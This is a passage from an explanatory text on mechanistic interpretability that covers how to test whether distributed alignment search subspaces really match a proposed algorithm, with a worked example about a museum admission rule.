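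In the other pretrained example, Llama-3.1-8B, a multi-task DAS subspace for a city's language had an IIA of only 14.3 per cent. Bucketing found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98 per cent each. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city into another should not change the output, so a subspace with no effect would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude only that the subspace separates a few large language groups and fails when the language has to change. The second bucket in the logic task has the same problem, because "*A* and *B*" is true there, which makes the answer always true. A bucket is good evidence for an alignment only if it contains many pairs where the swap should change the output, as the bucket of four positions does.

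Restricting the inputs also makes it harder to distinguish algorithms. On inputs where "*A* and *B*" is false, the hypotheses "this site holds the answer" and "this site holds *C*" predict the same result for every swap.

### How many alignments fit?

Rival algorithms can fit the same network even when its inputs are not restricted. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways, such as "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)" or "(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)". The researchers counted 56 such algorithms of limited depth and tested two of them by hand. Both matched the network with an IIA of 100 per cent, through a total of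 159 mappings.

The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further.

The count of 159 overstates the disagreement, since some mappings may differ only in which of several similar neurons they use. The more serious problem is that both algorithms fit. XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few swaps on which two algorithms could disagree. A richer task might separate them better. But these mappings used only sets of neurons, and DAS allows at least as many mappings.

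Méloux and colleagues point out that several valid explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. But choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify which algorithm the network runs, because many simple candidates remain. Using more varied swaps works better. If at least one alignment fits perfectly, adding swaps can only rule out competing alignments.

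Some alignments look different but make the same claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) starts with a correct alignment in which each variable has its own block of coordinates. It proves that every alignment of this sort is preserved by any invertible change of coordinates inside a block, and by reordering coordinates while keeping track of which block they belong to. Any other invertible change breaks at least one such alignment.

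Their simplest example of a harmful change starts with two yes/no coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with its own variable. The new coordinates are $y_1$, which is 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and $y_2 = x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the experimenter can no longer set the first variable by giving one block a fixed value. Reading that variable also requires both coordinates.

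For DAS, a researcher comparing repeated searches should therefore compare the subspaces, using $QQ^\top$, rather than the axes inside them. Different subspaces are a reason to suspect a conflict, but they don't prove one. The theorem covers all alignments on the given blocks, but a particular alignment can still hold after a change that mixes the blocks. For example, if a variable records only whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, flipping both whenever a coordinate from another block is 1 leaves the variable unchanged.

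Zaghw and colleagues also transferred edits between separately trained autoencoders on artificial data by mapping each block of one to the matching block of another. The edits had nearly the intended effect, with an error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for the reconstructions themselves. This result covers only the four of ten additional autoencoders that had learned to reconstruct the data well. The theorem assumes that the blocks and the alignment are already correct, so it helps to count alignments but not to find or confirm one.

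**Comparing networks directly.** In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) regard a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient. They instead test whether two networks run the same algorithm, without identifying that algorithm. They change parts of one network that don't affect the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. If the altered version's hidden states resemble the other network's as much as they resemble the original's, the two networks count as equivalent.

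The method was checked on six transformers written to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. On a similarity scale where 1 means indistinguishable, different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. A researcher who can build a network known to run the proposed algorithm could compare it with the network being studied. Similar hidden states are still indirect evidence, and the method relies on knowing which parts of the network don't matter.

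### One alignment through the tests

For example, a language model might read a museum's admission rule and a visitor's details, then answer "free" or "pay". Entry is free for anyone who is under the age limit or lives in the town. The proposed algorithm has two variables, *Young* and *Local*, and outputs "free" if either is true. A researcher runs DAS for *Young* with four dimensions and gets an IIA of 93 per cent on new pairs. The researcher should first run the tests that may change the alignment, because a changed alignment has to pass the other tests again.

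If each variable is true half the time, swapping *Young* should change the answer in only a quarter of pairs, so a swap with no effect would score 75 per cent. On the pairs where the answer should change, the alignment scores 80 per cent, and the researcher uses only these pairs after that.

For the control task, the researcher replaces "free" and "pay" with two unrelated words. With four dimensions, the search produces the right unrelated word on 60 per cent of pairs. With one dimension, it does so on 5 per cent, while the score on the real task drops only from 80 to 78, so the researcher keeps the single direction. The swapped states are twice as far from natural states as natural states are from each other. Retraining with the penalty removes most of this gap and leaves the score at 78.

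None of the 20 randomised networks reaches 78 per cent, so $\hat p$ is 0.048. The direction works almost as well with new towns and new wording, the kind of change under which the untrained language model's map failed. In the intervention landscape, young and older visitors fall in the regions that produce their own answers. The direction also passes a test that a parasite would probably have failed: removing it lowers the model's ordinary accuracy from 97 to 74 per cent, while removing random directions has no effect.

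Bucketing the prompts by format explains most of the remaining errors. Swaps succeed 96 per cent of the time when both prompts give the visitor's age, but only 55 per cent of the time when at least one gives a year of birth. The researcher limits the claim to prompts that give an age.

The direction could still hold the visitor's age instead of the result of comparing it with the limit. These two possibilities predict the same answers when every prompt has the same limit, so the researcher varies the limit. In one pair, the base has a limit of 12 and a 40-year-old visitor from out of town, and the source has a limit of 18 and a 15-year-old visitor. Swapping in *Young* from the source should give "free", but swapping in the age should give "pay", since 15 is over the base's limit. On pairs like this, the model gives the answer predicted by *Young* 91 per cent of the time. Five repeated searches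 also find nearly the same direction.

| Test | Error caught | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Score only pairs where the answer should change | A high score from a swap with no effect | The search may have forced the answers |
| Control task, at several subspace sizes | A map flexible enough to reach arbitrary targets | The real task may be easier to fake than the control |
| Distance from natural hidden states | Success through units that are normally silent | A parasite can stay within the normal range |
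| Randomised networks | A match that owes nothing to training | Training may have produced another algorithm |
| New inputs, landscape and ablation | Memorised cases and parasites | The network may compensate for what is removed |
| Bucketing | An average that hides systematic failures | More algorithms agree on fewer inputs |
| Swaps that separate rivals, and repeated searches | Another algorithm or subspace that fits as well | Nobody may have thought of the right rival |
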